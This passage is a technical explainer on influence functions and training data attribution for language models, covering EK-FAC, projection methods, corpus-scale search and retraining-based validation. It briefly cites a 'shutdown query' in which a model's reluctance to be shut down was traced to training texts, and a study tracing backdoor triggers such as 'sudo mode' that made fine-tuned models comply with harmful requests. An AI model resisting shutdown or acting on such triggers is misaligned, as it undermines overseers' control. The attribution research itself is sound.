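The symbol ⊘ means entry-by-entry division. In the single-weight example, EK-FAC measures the average of u²δ² directly and gets the correct value of 8 or 0. With many weights, it corrects the curvatures but not the directions, so error remains if the true directions of high and low curvature don't match pairs of eigenvectors from A and S.

EK-FAC is cheap to invert but takes a good deal of memory. These are the sizes for the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs:

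| Item | Numbers to store |
|---|---|
| The layer's weights | 67 million |
| The layer's part of G | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| K-FAC's matrices A and S | 285 million |
| EK-FAC's eigenvectors and corrected curvatures | 352 million |
| EK-FAC with A and S each split into two blocks | 210 million |

For a 4,096 × 16,384 weight matrix, EK-FAC stores 4,096² + 16,384² + 4,096 × 16,384 numbers, or 5.25 per weight. To save memory on their 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues split A and S into two blocks each and ignored the links between blocks. When they tried such splits on an 810-million-parameter model, the influence scores still correlated closely with those computed without splitting.

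Language models complicate the method because the gradient for a text is a sum over all its tokens. The curvature for 512 tokens is 512 times that for one token if the tokens' contributions are independent, and 512² times if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues expect the factor to vary between these extremes depending on the direction. Directions related to grammatical roles may be nearly independent from token to token, while those related to topic probably stay correlated over long stretches. The team therefore estimated A and S as if tokens were independent, but used the gradient of the whole text to measure the corrected curvatures. They set λ in each layer to a tenth of the average corrected curvature.

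They also calculated influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately and contain most of a language model's parameters. They held fixed the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. The method can also be applied to attention layers, since they too contain weight matrices. Sindlinger and colleagues fitted K-FAC to every weight matrix except the word embeddings and the output layer.

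EK-FAC can also speed up an iterative solver. The ASTRA method uses it to even out the curvatures before running steps similar to LiSSA's. In the two-direction example, dividing each curvature by an approximately correct estimate would bring both close to 1, so a few steps would be enough. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) cites ASTRA as evidence that a more exact inverse product improves attribution.

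### Cheaper choices

Replacing the inverse with the identity matrix takes the least computation. It leaves q unchanged, which gives gradient similarity, and needs no preparatory pass over the data. TracIn, a method from 2020, sums the dot products of the example's and the query's gradients at several points in training, while gradient similarity uses only the last point. Neither method discounts directions of high curvature, so two texts can score highly because both affect something the model uses everywhere.

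Random projection multiplies each gradient by the same random matrix, which gives a much shorter list of numbers while approximately preserving the dot products between gradients. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses these shorter gradients. According to *MAGIC* (2025), a paper on a rival method, TRAK also replaces the trained network with a linear approximation around its final parameters and computes influence for that approximation. After projection, the curvature matrix has one row per projected number instead of one per parameter, so it is small enough to invert directly.

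Reducing the 67 million gradient entries of the example layer to 4,096 numbers would take a random matrix with 275 billion entries. LoGra, from Choe and colleagues, avoids such a large matrix by projecting u and δ separately before multiplying them, as *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains. If it shortens each to 64 numbers, the result is again 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, but the two random matrices have only 1.3 million entries in total. LoGra also doesn't need to construct the full gradient.

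Projecting gradients may work poorly with a curvature correction. Grosse and colleagues point out that multiplying by (G + λI)⁻¹ makes most directions roughly equally important, so projecting onto a few of them might lose a lot of information. Applying the correction before projecting is safer, but again requires constructing full gradients.

TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues designed for pretraining data and tested on fact tracing, estimates curvature after projecting the gradients. Its curvature matrix is the autocorrelation of the projected gradients, the average outer product of each with itself. It computes these gradients from the text's own next tokens, whereas K-FAC samples tokens from the model's predictions. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the resulting matrix only loosely approximates the Hessian, even near a minimum. TrackStar also calculates an autocorrelation matrix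 for the queries and mixes it with the first, which reduces the weight of the 1,000 directions most typical of queries. This probably helps when all the queries follow one template, such as "X was born in Y", because their gradients share a component unrelated to X or Y. TrackStar then scales every gradient to the same length, so a text can't rank highly just because its gradient is large.

### The Bayesian influence function

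The Bayesian influence function uses no Hessian. It makes many small random changes to the trained parameters and records the losses on the training examples and the query each time. If the loss on an example tends to rise and fall together with the loss on the query, the example supports the query. The score is the negative covariance of the two losses:

−Cov(L(z, θ), f(θ))

The method samples the parameters θ from a probability distribution that favours low training loss and values close to the trained ones. It does this by taking ordinary gradient steps with added random noise and a pull back towards the trained parameters.

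In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the distribution for θ without the pull is a bell curve centred on 4 with a variance of 1/4. The covariance between the loss on the 10 and the loss on the query, the number 3, is −1.47. This is the predicted change in the query loss when the 10 is removed, and it is close to the influence function's prediction of −1.5. The two differ slightly because the covariance reflects the curvature of both losses as well as their slopes. Accounting for curvature barely improves the prediction here, since the true change was 0.

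*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* compares the computation required by its method and EK-FAC. The Bayesian method has no matrices to fit, but it must compute the loss on every training example and query for every random draw. EK-FAC requires less computation for scoring whole texts against many queries, because it can reuse the fitted matrices for all of them. The Bayesian method requires less for a few queries, or for measuring how each token in one text affects each token in another. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, this token-level version linked tokens that look nothing alike, such as "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three".

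K-FAC's independence assumptions introduce an error that more data cannot remove. The Bayesian estimate should get closer to its target with more draws, but sampling from the posterior is difficult for neural networks, so the estimate may be biased however many draws a researcher takes.

### How much accuracy each approximation loses

Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC, LiSSA and gradient similarity against the PBRF, the response function that a damped Gauss-Newton influence function approximates. They trained small networks on two regression datasets and three image datasets, and took 500 random training examples from each. They solved the PBRF's training problem directly and calculated how well each method's scores correlated with the results. They also tested an 810-million-parameter language model on five queries, including the shutdown query, although they could only approximate the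 PBRF for that model. In every test, EK-FAC correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA, and both did better than gradient similarity. EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA when there were several queries, even counting the time to fit its matrices.

This is good evidence that EK-FAC can replace LiSSA, but weaker evidence against gradient similarity. The PBRF's exact derivative contains (G + λI)⁻¹, so a test against the PBRF favours methods that approximate that matrix, whether or not doing so helps to predict the results of retraining.

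The choice of matrix also affected which texts ranked highest. Grosse and colleagues searched 100,000 pretraining texts for those that most influenced the 810-million-parameter model to complete "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". Key terms from the query appeared in 36 of the top 50 texts ranked by EK-FAC, but in only 10 of the top 50 ranked by gradient similarity. For the shutdown query, EK-FAC's top text was a talk about the Spartans that shared the phrase "as long as possible", while gradient similarity ranked a set of craft instructions with no apparent connection first. In this model, the curvature correction increased the overlap in wording, so leaving curvature out can't explain the overlap.

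Hong and colleagues tested whether influence scores predict the results of retraining better when the Hessian is approximated more accurately. They used small networks that classify 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits, so that they could compute the exact Hessian. They measured the predictions with the linear datamodelling score (LDS). To calculate it, they retrained the network on random halves of the data, added up the influence scores of the examples in each half, and took the rank correlation between these sums and the retrained networks' results. Each setting took about 5,000 training runs.

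Accuracy generally fell with each further approximation. The exact Hessian was the most accurate, though often only slightly, followed by the full Gauss-Newton Hessian, the layer-by-layer version, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC usually added the most error to the matrix, but the step that added the most error didn't always reduce accuracy the most. After ten passes through the data, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian accounted for under 4 per cent of the total error in the matrix but 72 per cent of the loss in LDS. After a thousand passes, it accounted for only 5 per cent of the loss in LDS.

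The main appeal of the Gauss-Newton Hessian is that it remains usable when training stops early, but in these networks that was when it lost the most accuracy compared with the exact Hessian. The result may not carry over to language models. Hong and colleagues ignored directions with very little curvature instead of using damping, and they warn that larger networks may behave differently.

In *Bergson*, a paper on an open-source attribution library, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measured LDS for GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They retrained it 400 times on different subsets of the text and averaged the results over 50 queries.

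| Method | Information used | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Several points in training, with approximate curvature | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Final model, with full gradients | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Final model, with projected gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC differentiates through the whole training run, so it doesn't need to invert a Hessian. EK-FAC's results were much closer to TrackStar's than to MAGIC's, which suggests that a better curvature matrix for the final model would close only part of the gap to MAGIC. SOURCE's results also suggest this, since it approximates curvature too but does better by using more of the training run. The difference between EK-FAC and TrackStar is harder to interpret, because TrackStar compressed each weight matrix's gradient to 1,024 numbers, while EK-FAC used uncompressed gradients.

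Sindlinger and colleagues compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC in pretraining, using projected gradients for all three. K-FAC was best at finding sentences with each of four grammatical patterns, TrackStar was best at finding sentences about facts, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

They also found almost no benefit from EK-FAC's correction. On average, 56.1 per cent of EK-FAC's top ten sentences contained the grammatical pattern, compared with 55.9 per cent of K-FAC's, and the two methods' scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.97. Hong and colleagues found a much larger difference, but they were predicting the results of retraining, which may require more precise scores than finding sentences that contain a known pattern.

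Replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which reduces influence to gradient similarity, sometimes works just as well. Jaburi and colleagues (2025) studied harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the subject of the fine-tuning data. Sindlinger and colleagues cite them for the finding that gradient similarity often matches EK-FAC in fine-tuning. The two may match because separating the harmful half of a dataset from the benign half takes only a rough ranking. Picking out a few texts from millions depends instead on the extreme end of the ranking, where a few badly scaled directions can determine which texts come first.

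## Computing gradients for a whole training corpus

Once a researcher has v, the query's gradient after the curvature correction, each influence score takes only one dot product with a training example's gradient. But every candidate text needs its own gradient. Grosse and colleagues point out that computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus takes as much compute as pretraining did, and that researchers must repeat this computation for each query unless the queries share a search.

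A language model takes about two operations per parameter to process one token, and computing the gradient takes about four more. For 7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 10¹², or about 4 × 10²² operations. Pretraining on the same tokens takes about the same number, because it consists of the same two steps plus a parameter update that takes comparatively few operations. For a sequence of 512 tokens, the gradient takes about 2 × 10¹³ operations and the dot product adds about 1.4 × 10¹⁰, less than a thousandth as many.

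### Why the gradients can't simply be stored

Computing all the gradients once and saving them for reuse would require a huge amount of storage. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB for each sequence. Gradients for ten million sequences would fill 140 petabytes, and at 512 tokens each, those sequences would make up only about half a per cent of a trillion-token corpus.

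Reading the gradients back would also be slow. A solid-state drive that reads 7 GB per second takes two seconds to read one gradient, while Liu and colleagues' software computes and scores the gradients of about 84 sequences per second on four GPUs. Grosse and colleagues decided against saving full gradients because loading one takes longer than recomputing it.

A layer's gradient for a text is the sum of one product δuᵀ per token, so storing the vectors u and δ for each token preserves the gradient exactly. For a 512-token text, the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs then takes 10.5 million numbers instead of 67 million. If every layer had this shape, the total would fall from 140 petabytes to about 22, which is still far too much.

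### Filtering the candidates

Discarding most of the corpus first is the least compute-intensive way to avoid computing gradients. Grosse and colleagues tried this with a slightly modified version of BM25, a word-matching formula in the TF-IDF family. In their version, a shared token counts for roughly the logarithm of C/n, where C is the number of texts in the corpus and n is the number that contain the token. A token found in half of all texts adds about 0.7 and one found in a single text out of 10,000 adds about 9.2, so one rare name can outweigh a dozen common words.

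They kept the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences for each query and computed gradients only for those. For a trillion-token corpus, or about two billion sequences of 512 tokens, this cuts the number of gradients per query by a factor of nearly 200,000.

The filter also biases the result, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge. It may discard a passage that expresses the query's idea in other words before the passage's influence is computed, so the search can't find the cases where the model generalised furthest from the wording of its training text. Comparisons between queries become unreliable too. If two queries have different influential texts, the model may have learned the two responses from different sources, or the filter may have matched different words.

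A filtered search can't show that influence functions have a syntactic bias towards shared words, because all 10,000 candidates share words with the query before anyone computes a gradient. A fairer test would check whether the top-ranked texts share more words with the query than the other candidates that passed the filter, or would not filter at all.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, filter by meaning instead. They compute an embedding of each pretraining document and keep the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. They argue that documents with a similar meaning are more relevant and easier to interpret than documents that merely share text. They used the method to trace answers from a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model to its pretraining data. When the model answered that fortune cookies come from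 China, the most influential Wikipedia article was about fortune cookies. The article explained that they are not a Chinese tradition and that a very similar cookie was made in Kyoto in the nineteenth century.

An embedding filter keeps paraphrases that a word filter would miss, but it also favors documents on the same topic as the query. The filter had already selected documents on similar subjects, so the fact that the top article was about fortune cookies is weak evidence that the influence scores are accurate. The search also could not have found a text on another subject that taught the model to name a country when asked where something originated.

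### Sharing one pass among many queries

A training example's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so a single pass over the corpus can serve many queries if all the queries' corrected gradients fit in memory while the training gradients are computed. At full size, only a handful of these corrected gradients would fit.

Grosse and colleagues solved this by compressing the query gradients. A matrix has rank r if building it takes r products of the form δuᵀ. A 20-token query has a gradient of rank at most 20, because each token contributes one product. EK-FAC's correction divides the matrix entry by entry, which raises the rank, but the result is still close to a low-rank matrix. They kept 32 products per weight matrix, and the influence scores barely changed in their 52-billion-parameter model. In the example layer, this takes about 655,000 numbers instead of 67 million, so roughly a hundred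 compressed queries fit in the space of one uncompressed query, and they could hold hundreds in memory.

The extra queries then add very little time. When Liu and colleagues tested EK-FAC on a 410-million-parameter model, scoring 1,024 sequences took 223 seconds for one query and 230 seconds for sixteen.

Batching has no bias towards shared words, but the researcher must choose every query in advance. A surprising result often suggests a follow-up query, which requires another pass over the corpus.

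### Searching a sample

Even a shared pass over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute for Grosse and colleagues, so they searched an unfiltered sample. To choose its size, they scored about 5 million sequences and examined the 500 highest scores. For most queries, these followed a power law, which means each doubling of the score cuts the number of sequences that reach it by the same factor. They used the fitted curve to estimate how many sequences they needed to scan to find ten that scored at least as high as the top ten from the word filter. The estimate was about 5 million for most queries, and they scanned at least 10 million in their later experiments.

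This target ensures that the sample does about as well as the filter, but the sample may still miss the most influential texts in the corpus. Influence is also unevenly spread. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of scanned sequences supplied 12 to 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

A random sample of ten million sequences contains about one in 200 of those in a trillion-token corpus, so it has about a 0.5 per cent chance of including the single most influential sequence and about a 60 per cent chance of missing all of the top hundred. If a response repeats a speech that appears three times in the corpus, the sample has about a 1.5 per cent chance of containing a copy. Failing to find a source in such a sample is therefore almost no evidence that the model didn't copy one.

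Grosse and colleagues found no sequence with an influence score as high as 1 for any of the eight queries they plotted, and concluded that the model had learned these responses from many sequences together instead of from one or a few. A score of 1 means that adding a copy of the sequence would raise the log-probability of the response by 1, making it about 2.7 times as likely. Their conclusion is plausible, but the sample can't rule out a rare source outside it, and they acknowledge that they probably missed some sequences more influential than those they found.

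Sampling works better for questions about kinds of text. If thousands of stories about reluctant computers make a refusal to shut down more likely, a large sample will contain some of them. Sampling also doesn't select for shared words, so any lexical overlap among the top-ranked texts comes from the influence scores.

### Storing compressed gradients

A developer who expects regular new queries can make one pass over the corpus, compress each training gradient with a random projection, and store the results in an index. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Liu and colleagues tested has 196 weight matrices that count towards the score. If the projection reduces each matrix's gradient to 64 × 64 numbers, the compressed gradient for one sequence takes up about 1.6 megabytes. Ten million sequences take up 16 terabytes, instead of 140 petabytes without compression. For each new query, the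 software computes only that query's gradient, then projects it, corrects it and compares it with the stored ones.

Loading the index then becomes the slow part. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) timed LoGra on 1,000 queries and 233,000 training examples. It took 211 seconds, 96 per cent of which went on loading gradients. LoRIF loads less data by approximating each projected matrix as the product of two short vectors, so a 64 × 64 matrix takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. In the same test, this cut the total time to 11 seconds, and a less demanding approximation of the curvature matrix cut it to 7.

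The approximation loses information, but it saves enough storage to allow a larger projection. Doubling both sides of the projected matrix gives it four times as many entries but only doubles the storage when LoRIF keeps one product. Li and colleagues found that this improved accuracy more than keeping four products at the original size, which takes twice as much storage as the larger matrix with one product. They applied LoRIF to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Across their tests, it needed 2.3 to 20 times less storage than LoGra for comparable accuracy. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which looks for the training data that causes a loss of safety, uses the same format to store 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

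Liu and colleagues measured how projection alone affects accuracy. They trained three existing language models further on 512 short sequences, then repeated this training 50 times, leaving out one sequence each time. For each of 64 test texts, they calculated the rank correlation between the influence scores and the actual changes in loss. The times below are for scoring all 64 test texts on one B200 GPU.

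| Model | EK-FAC with projection: correlation | Time | EK-FAC without projection: correlation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.70 | 15 s | 0.66 | 17 s |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.42 | 50 s | 0.43 | 447 s |
| OLMo-3, 7 billion | 0.30 | 126 s | 0.40 | 3,444 s |

Projection made little difference to accuracy in the two smaller models. In the largest, it reduced the correlation by about a quarter but made the calculation 27 times faster. The comparison covers only three models, each from a different family, so it isn't clear that size caused the larger drop.

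An index still requires one gradient per training example, and it applies only to the version of the model that produced the gradients. Training already computes gradients, so a developer can record them then and avoid a separate pass over the corpus. Quirke and colleagues estimate that recording them with their library, Bergson, adds 17 per cent to the running time. These gradients are computed from the parameters at each step rather than those of the final model, so they suit methods that follow the training run. One such method, AdamW-influence, reached a correlation of 0.63 on the 7-billion-parameter model in 170 seconds, using a small random selection of gradient entries. It had an advantage in this test because the test measures the effect of repeating the same run with one sequence missing.

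### Doing without training gradients

AirRep replaces training gradients with embeddings learned for attribution. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 500-million-parameter language model on each of 10,000 small subsets of data and recorded its loss on held-out examples. They then trained a 30-million-parameter embedding model to predict which of two subsets would help more with a given example. Scoring a text then takes one pass through the embedding model and one dot product.

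AirRep's linear datamodelling score averaged 0.26 across four fine-tuning datasets, compared with 0.18 for the best version of LoGra. AirRep used about 80 times less computation and about 50 times less storage. Its embedding model scored 0.08 before being trained on attribution, so semantic similarity explains little of the result.

Part of AirRep's lead comes from how it scores groups of examples. LoGra adds up the scores of the examples in a subset, while AirRep gives more weight to those most closely related to the query. When Sun and colleagues trained a version without this weighting, it scored 0.20, only slightly better than LoGra. The full margin may therefore overstate AirRep's benefit for ranking single documents.

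The savings also depend on the number of texts. AirRep must be trained first. If it is trained from scratch, AirRep and LoGra take equally long at about 475,000 examples, or 5.6 hours on one A100 GPU. In 24 hours, AirRep can process over 100 million examples and LoGra about 2 million. This comparison uses a lightly trained AirRep that is about as accurate as a smaller version of LoGra, not the best one. Sun and colleagues tested AirRep only on fine-tuning. Extending it to pretraining would be hard because its training data come from thousands of complete training runs.

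Bidirectional gradient optimisation avoids computing gradients for the training texts. It measures how training on the response changes the model's loss on each training text, rather than how each training text affects the response. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) make two copies of the model, then train one for ten steps to make the response more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. A training text's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies.

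The connection with influence functions is close. Suppose the two copies lie a small distance η from the trained parameters in opposite directions along v. Then:

L(z, θˢ + ηv) − L(z, θˢ − ηv) ≈ 2η vᵀ∇L(z, θˢ)

The right-hand side is the dot product from the influence score times a constant, so we can estimate it from two loss measurements without computing the gradient of z. The actual method takes larger steps and uses a much simpler curvature correction, with one number per parameter. It also discards the sign, so it can't distinguish a text that supports the response from one that opposes it.

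The method needs less memory but saves only a third of the computation. Measuring the loss takes two operations per parameter per token, so the method's two passes take four, while computing a gradient takes six. On the trillion-token corpus, this reduces the total from 4.2 × 10²² operations to 2.8 × 10²². The method also creates two new copies of the model for each query, so queries can't share the passes. Berdoz and colleagues call the method impractical for industrial models.

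They tested it on two small models, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia and one on 2 million tokens of literature. For each method, they trained the model for one more step on the top-ranked texts and measured the percentage change in the probability of the response.

| Method | Wikipedia, top text | Wikipedia, top 10 | Literature, top text | Literature, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random texts | 1.6 | 8.8 | 42.9 | 50.0 |
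| TrackStar | 3.9 | 8.9 | 61.7 | 56.2 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 57.0 | 75.7 | 103.0 |
| Gecko, an embedding model | 43.5 | 29.9 | 127.5 | 215.8 |
| Bidirectional gradient optimisation | 133.8 | 77.7 | 98.3 | 355.1 |

The measure counts rises and falls in probability alike. This suits a method that ignores the sign, but it doesn't show that the top-ranked texts supported the response. A retraining test on the literature model gives better evidence, though it covered only four responses. Deleting the texts that the bidirectional method ranked highest raised the loss on those responses more than deleting the texts chosen by BM25, TrackStar or Gecko.

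### What current libraries can handle

Two open-source libraries from 2026 implement most of these techniques. One of them, Bergson, from Quirke and colleagues, can build an index on disk and search it either exactly or, for speed, approximately with FAISS. It can also score texts as it reads them and keep only the scores. This avoids storing or compressing the gradients but requires the queries in advance. On one machine with eight A100 GPUs, Bergson handled models of up to 72 billion parameters with gradient similarity and up to 14 billion with EK-FAC.

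The other library, dattri-LLM from Liu and colleagues, ran EK-FAC with projected gradients on models of up to 110 billion parameters, using four H200 GPUs. The speeds below are for 512-token sequences. The figures in the last column are extrapolated from runs of only 512 sequences.

| Model size | Sequences per second | Time for ten million sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 337 | 8 hours |
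| 7 billion | 84 | 33 hours |
| 32 billion | 16 | 7 days |
| 110 billion | 5.6 | 21 days |

A long scan might run faster than this, because the measured times include fitting the curvature matrices, which is needed only once. Including the fitting time also makes the libraries hard to compare. In the same benchmark, Bergson processed 0.5 sequences per second with the 7-billion-parameter model, but it was fitting much larger, uncompressed matrices. When both libraries used uncompressed EK-FAC on a 410-million-parameter model, dattri-LLM took 223 seconds and Bergson took 278.

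A university group could therefore now search a sample as large as the one Grosse and colleagues used, at least for a 7-billion-parameter model. Searching the full trillion tokens at the same speed would take four H200s about 270 days, or 26,000 GPU-hours. A company with a thousand such GPUs could finish in about a day if the work divided evenly among them, and could process hundreds of queries in the same search.

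## Whether influence scores predict what retraining does

A university group can now compute influence scores for millions of texts, but the scores may still be wrong. Researchers can test them directly by changing the training data, retraining the model and comparing the result with the prediction. They can delete one example, give it more weight, or delete a group of examples. Each change requires at least one new training run, so nearly all the evidence comes from small networks and fine-tuning.

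### Removing data and comparing

Deleting a single example usually has too small an effect to measure, so many tests delete groups. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) took 100 test examples that a classifier got right. For each one, they deleted the training examples ranked as most supportive of the correct answer and checked whether retrained classifiers got the test example wrong. This tests the highest-ranked training examples, which are the ones people read.

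The linear datamodelling score (LDS), which Hong and colleagues used, tests influence scores on random subsets of the training data. It is the rank correlation between each subset's summed influence scores and the result of retraining on that subset, with the result preferably averaged over several runs. The LDS is 1 if the two rankings match, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

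Suppose examples A, B, C and D have scores of 5, 2, 1 and 0, where a positive score means the example supports the response. The subsets AB, AC, BD and CD have sums of 7, 6, 2 and 1. If models retrained on each of these subsets assign the response log-probabilities of −2.0, −2.3, −3.1 and −2.9, the sums predict the right order except that BD and CD are swapped, and the LDS is 0.8. Researchers usually report the average LDS over many queries.

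A high LDS shows that the scores can predict which of two random datasets will make a response more likely. It doesn't show that they can predict how much more likely, because doubling every score leaves the order unchanged. It also doesn't guarantee that the top twenty texts are the most influential ones, since each random subset mixes a few influential examples with many others.

The LDS also relies on adding up the effects of individual texts. When a text is duplicated, each copy's leave-one-out effect is near zero, so the sum wrongly predicts that deleting every copy would change almost nothing. A method could therefore estimate every leave-one-out effect perfectly and still have a poor LDS.

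The test takes a lot of computation. Bae, Lin and colleagues retrained between 5 and 100 times on each of 100 subsets, for a total of 500 to 10,000 training runs per setting.

### Fragility in image classifiers

Koh and Liang found a good match between influence scores and retraining in an image network with 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether the match held in other networks. They started with an iris flower classifier small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. They deleted one training example at a time, continued training from the existing parameters, and compared the results with the influence estimates for the test flower that the network predicted worst.

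The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

For larger networks, they retrained without each of the 40 training images that scored highest for a given test image. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs, and "hardest" means the test image with the highest loss.

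| Network | Digits, hardest image | Digits, median image | CIFAR-10, hardest image | CIFAR-10, median image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 2,600 parameters | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet, 44,000 parameters | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The correlation between influence scores and the effects of retraining was generally lower for deeper networks, but it also depended a good deal on the test image. Weight decay didn't always help. For ResNet18 and the hardest CIFAR-10 image, the correlation was 0.69 without weight decay and 0.42 with it.

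On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlation between influence scores and retraining results was below 0.15 for both of the test images that Basu and colleagues tried. But the retraining results were also open to doubt, because each run made two more passes through the data. When they made two extra passes without deleting anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Deleting one photograph out of 1.2 million is unlikely to change the loss that much, so the retraining results probably reflected the extra training more than the deletion.

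A low correlation can therefore result from a flawed test as well as from inaccurate scores. For this reason, *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examines these experiments and the metrics and procedures researchers use to validate influence functions.

Bae and colleagues (2022) deleted 20 random images of digits, one at a time, from the training data of five networks. They compared the same influence estimates with three targets: retraining from scratch, continuing training from the trained parameters, and their proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which describes how the trained model would adjust while staying close to its current predictions.

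| What the estimates should predict | Rank correlation across the five networks |
|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | −0.08 to 0.12 |
| Continuing from the trained parameters | −0.51 to 0.58 |
| PBRF | 0.52 to 0.99 |

With only 20 deletions per network, chance could easily produce the correlations in the first row. The formula approximated the PBRF reasonably well, but the PBRF did not match the results of retraining.

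Basu and colleagues probably got higher correlations because they tested the highest-scoring examples, whose effects are easier to measure. In the small digit network, their correlations fell considerably when they tested examples at the 30th percentile of influence instead.

Some researchers now use the PBRF instead of retraining as their reference, as *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) does for groups of examples.

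### Tests on fine-tuned language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, concluded that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. They ranked the fine-tuning examples with gradient similarity, LiSSA and DataInf, a fast approximation for models fine-tuned with LoRA. They compared these methods with RepSim, which measures how similar the model's internal activations are on two texts.

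They set three tasks:

- **Harmful data.** The fine-tuning data mixed 20 harmful examples with benign ones. Given a harmful response, the method should rank a harmful example first.
- **Classes.** The examples fell into categories, such as five emotions or ten kinds of arithmetic. The method should rank an example from the query's category first.
- **Backdoors.** Trigger phrases such as "sudo mode" made the model comply with harmful requests. The method should rank an example with the same trigger first.

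The table shows how often each method succeeded on Llama 2, in per cent.

| Task | Gradient similarity | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 40 examples | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful data, 20 of 250 examples | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Grammatical transformations | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
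| Backdoor, one trigger | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Backdoor, five triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

When 20 of the 250 examples were harmful, picking at random would have succeeded 8 per cent of the time. LiSSA and gradient similarity did much worse. For a response about insider trading, both ranked an explanation of linear regression first.

The assumption that an example from the expected group caused the response is fairly safe for the harmful data. Llama 2 complied with about 90 per cent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the mixture, but with under 1 per cent after fine-tuning on benign examples alone. A ranking that puts a benign example first has therefore very probably missed the cause. The assumption is weaker for emotions and arithmetic, where an example from another category may have taught the model how to set out its answer.

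RepSim's success doesn't show that it finds causes either. For the insider trading query, its top-ranked example was about identity theft and opened with the same words as the query, "Give step-by-step instructions". One small model had written all the harmful responses in the fine-tuning data, so RepSim might have picked them out by style alone.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on only the examples that each method ranked highest. RepSim's selections produced better models for emotions and grammatical transformations, and all the methods did about equally well for arithmetic. This shows which examples make a good training set on their own, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing them from the full set.

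They blame the poor results on errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence, and the definition of influence itself.

They argue that a large model's Hessian has almost no curvature in most directions, so the damped inverse is close to the identity matrix divided by λ and influence reduces to gradient similarity. LiSSA and gradient similarity did give nearly identical results in their comparison, which did not include EK-FAC. But a few curved directions can matter a lot if the gradients lie mostly along them. With λ = 0.1 and a curvature of 10, the damped inverse is about 0.1 in that direction, while the identity approximation gives 10. LiSSA also starts from the uncorrected gradient, so stopping it too soon would also make its results resemble gradient similarity.

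They found that the accuracy of the gradient-based methods was unstable during fine-tuning, while RepSim's stayed high. Influence functions assume that training has settled at a minimum, and it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has reached one.

They consider the definition of influence the most fundamental problem, because a change in parameters need not change behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and fine-tuning on benign data moved Llama 2's parameters equally far, but only the harmful data made it unsafe. This is the weakest of the three explanations, because an influence score depends on the direction of the movement as well as its distance. The score multiplies the predicted movement of the parameters by the query's gradient, so two movements of the same length can have very different scores.

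### When two runs on the same data differ

Suppose the log-probability of a response varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and deleting one document lowers it by 0.001 on average. The difference between one run with the document and one without it would be almost entirely due to chance. Estimating the average drop with a standard error of half its size would take about 20,000 runs with the document and 20,000 without it.

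In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom divide the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

expected error = (prediction − average result)² + variance of the results between runs

A better attribution method can reduce only the first part, because the second comes from the randomness of training, which no method can attribute to the data.

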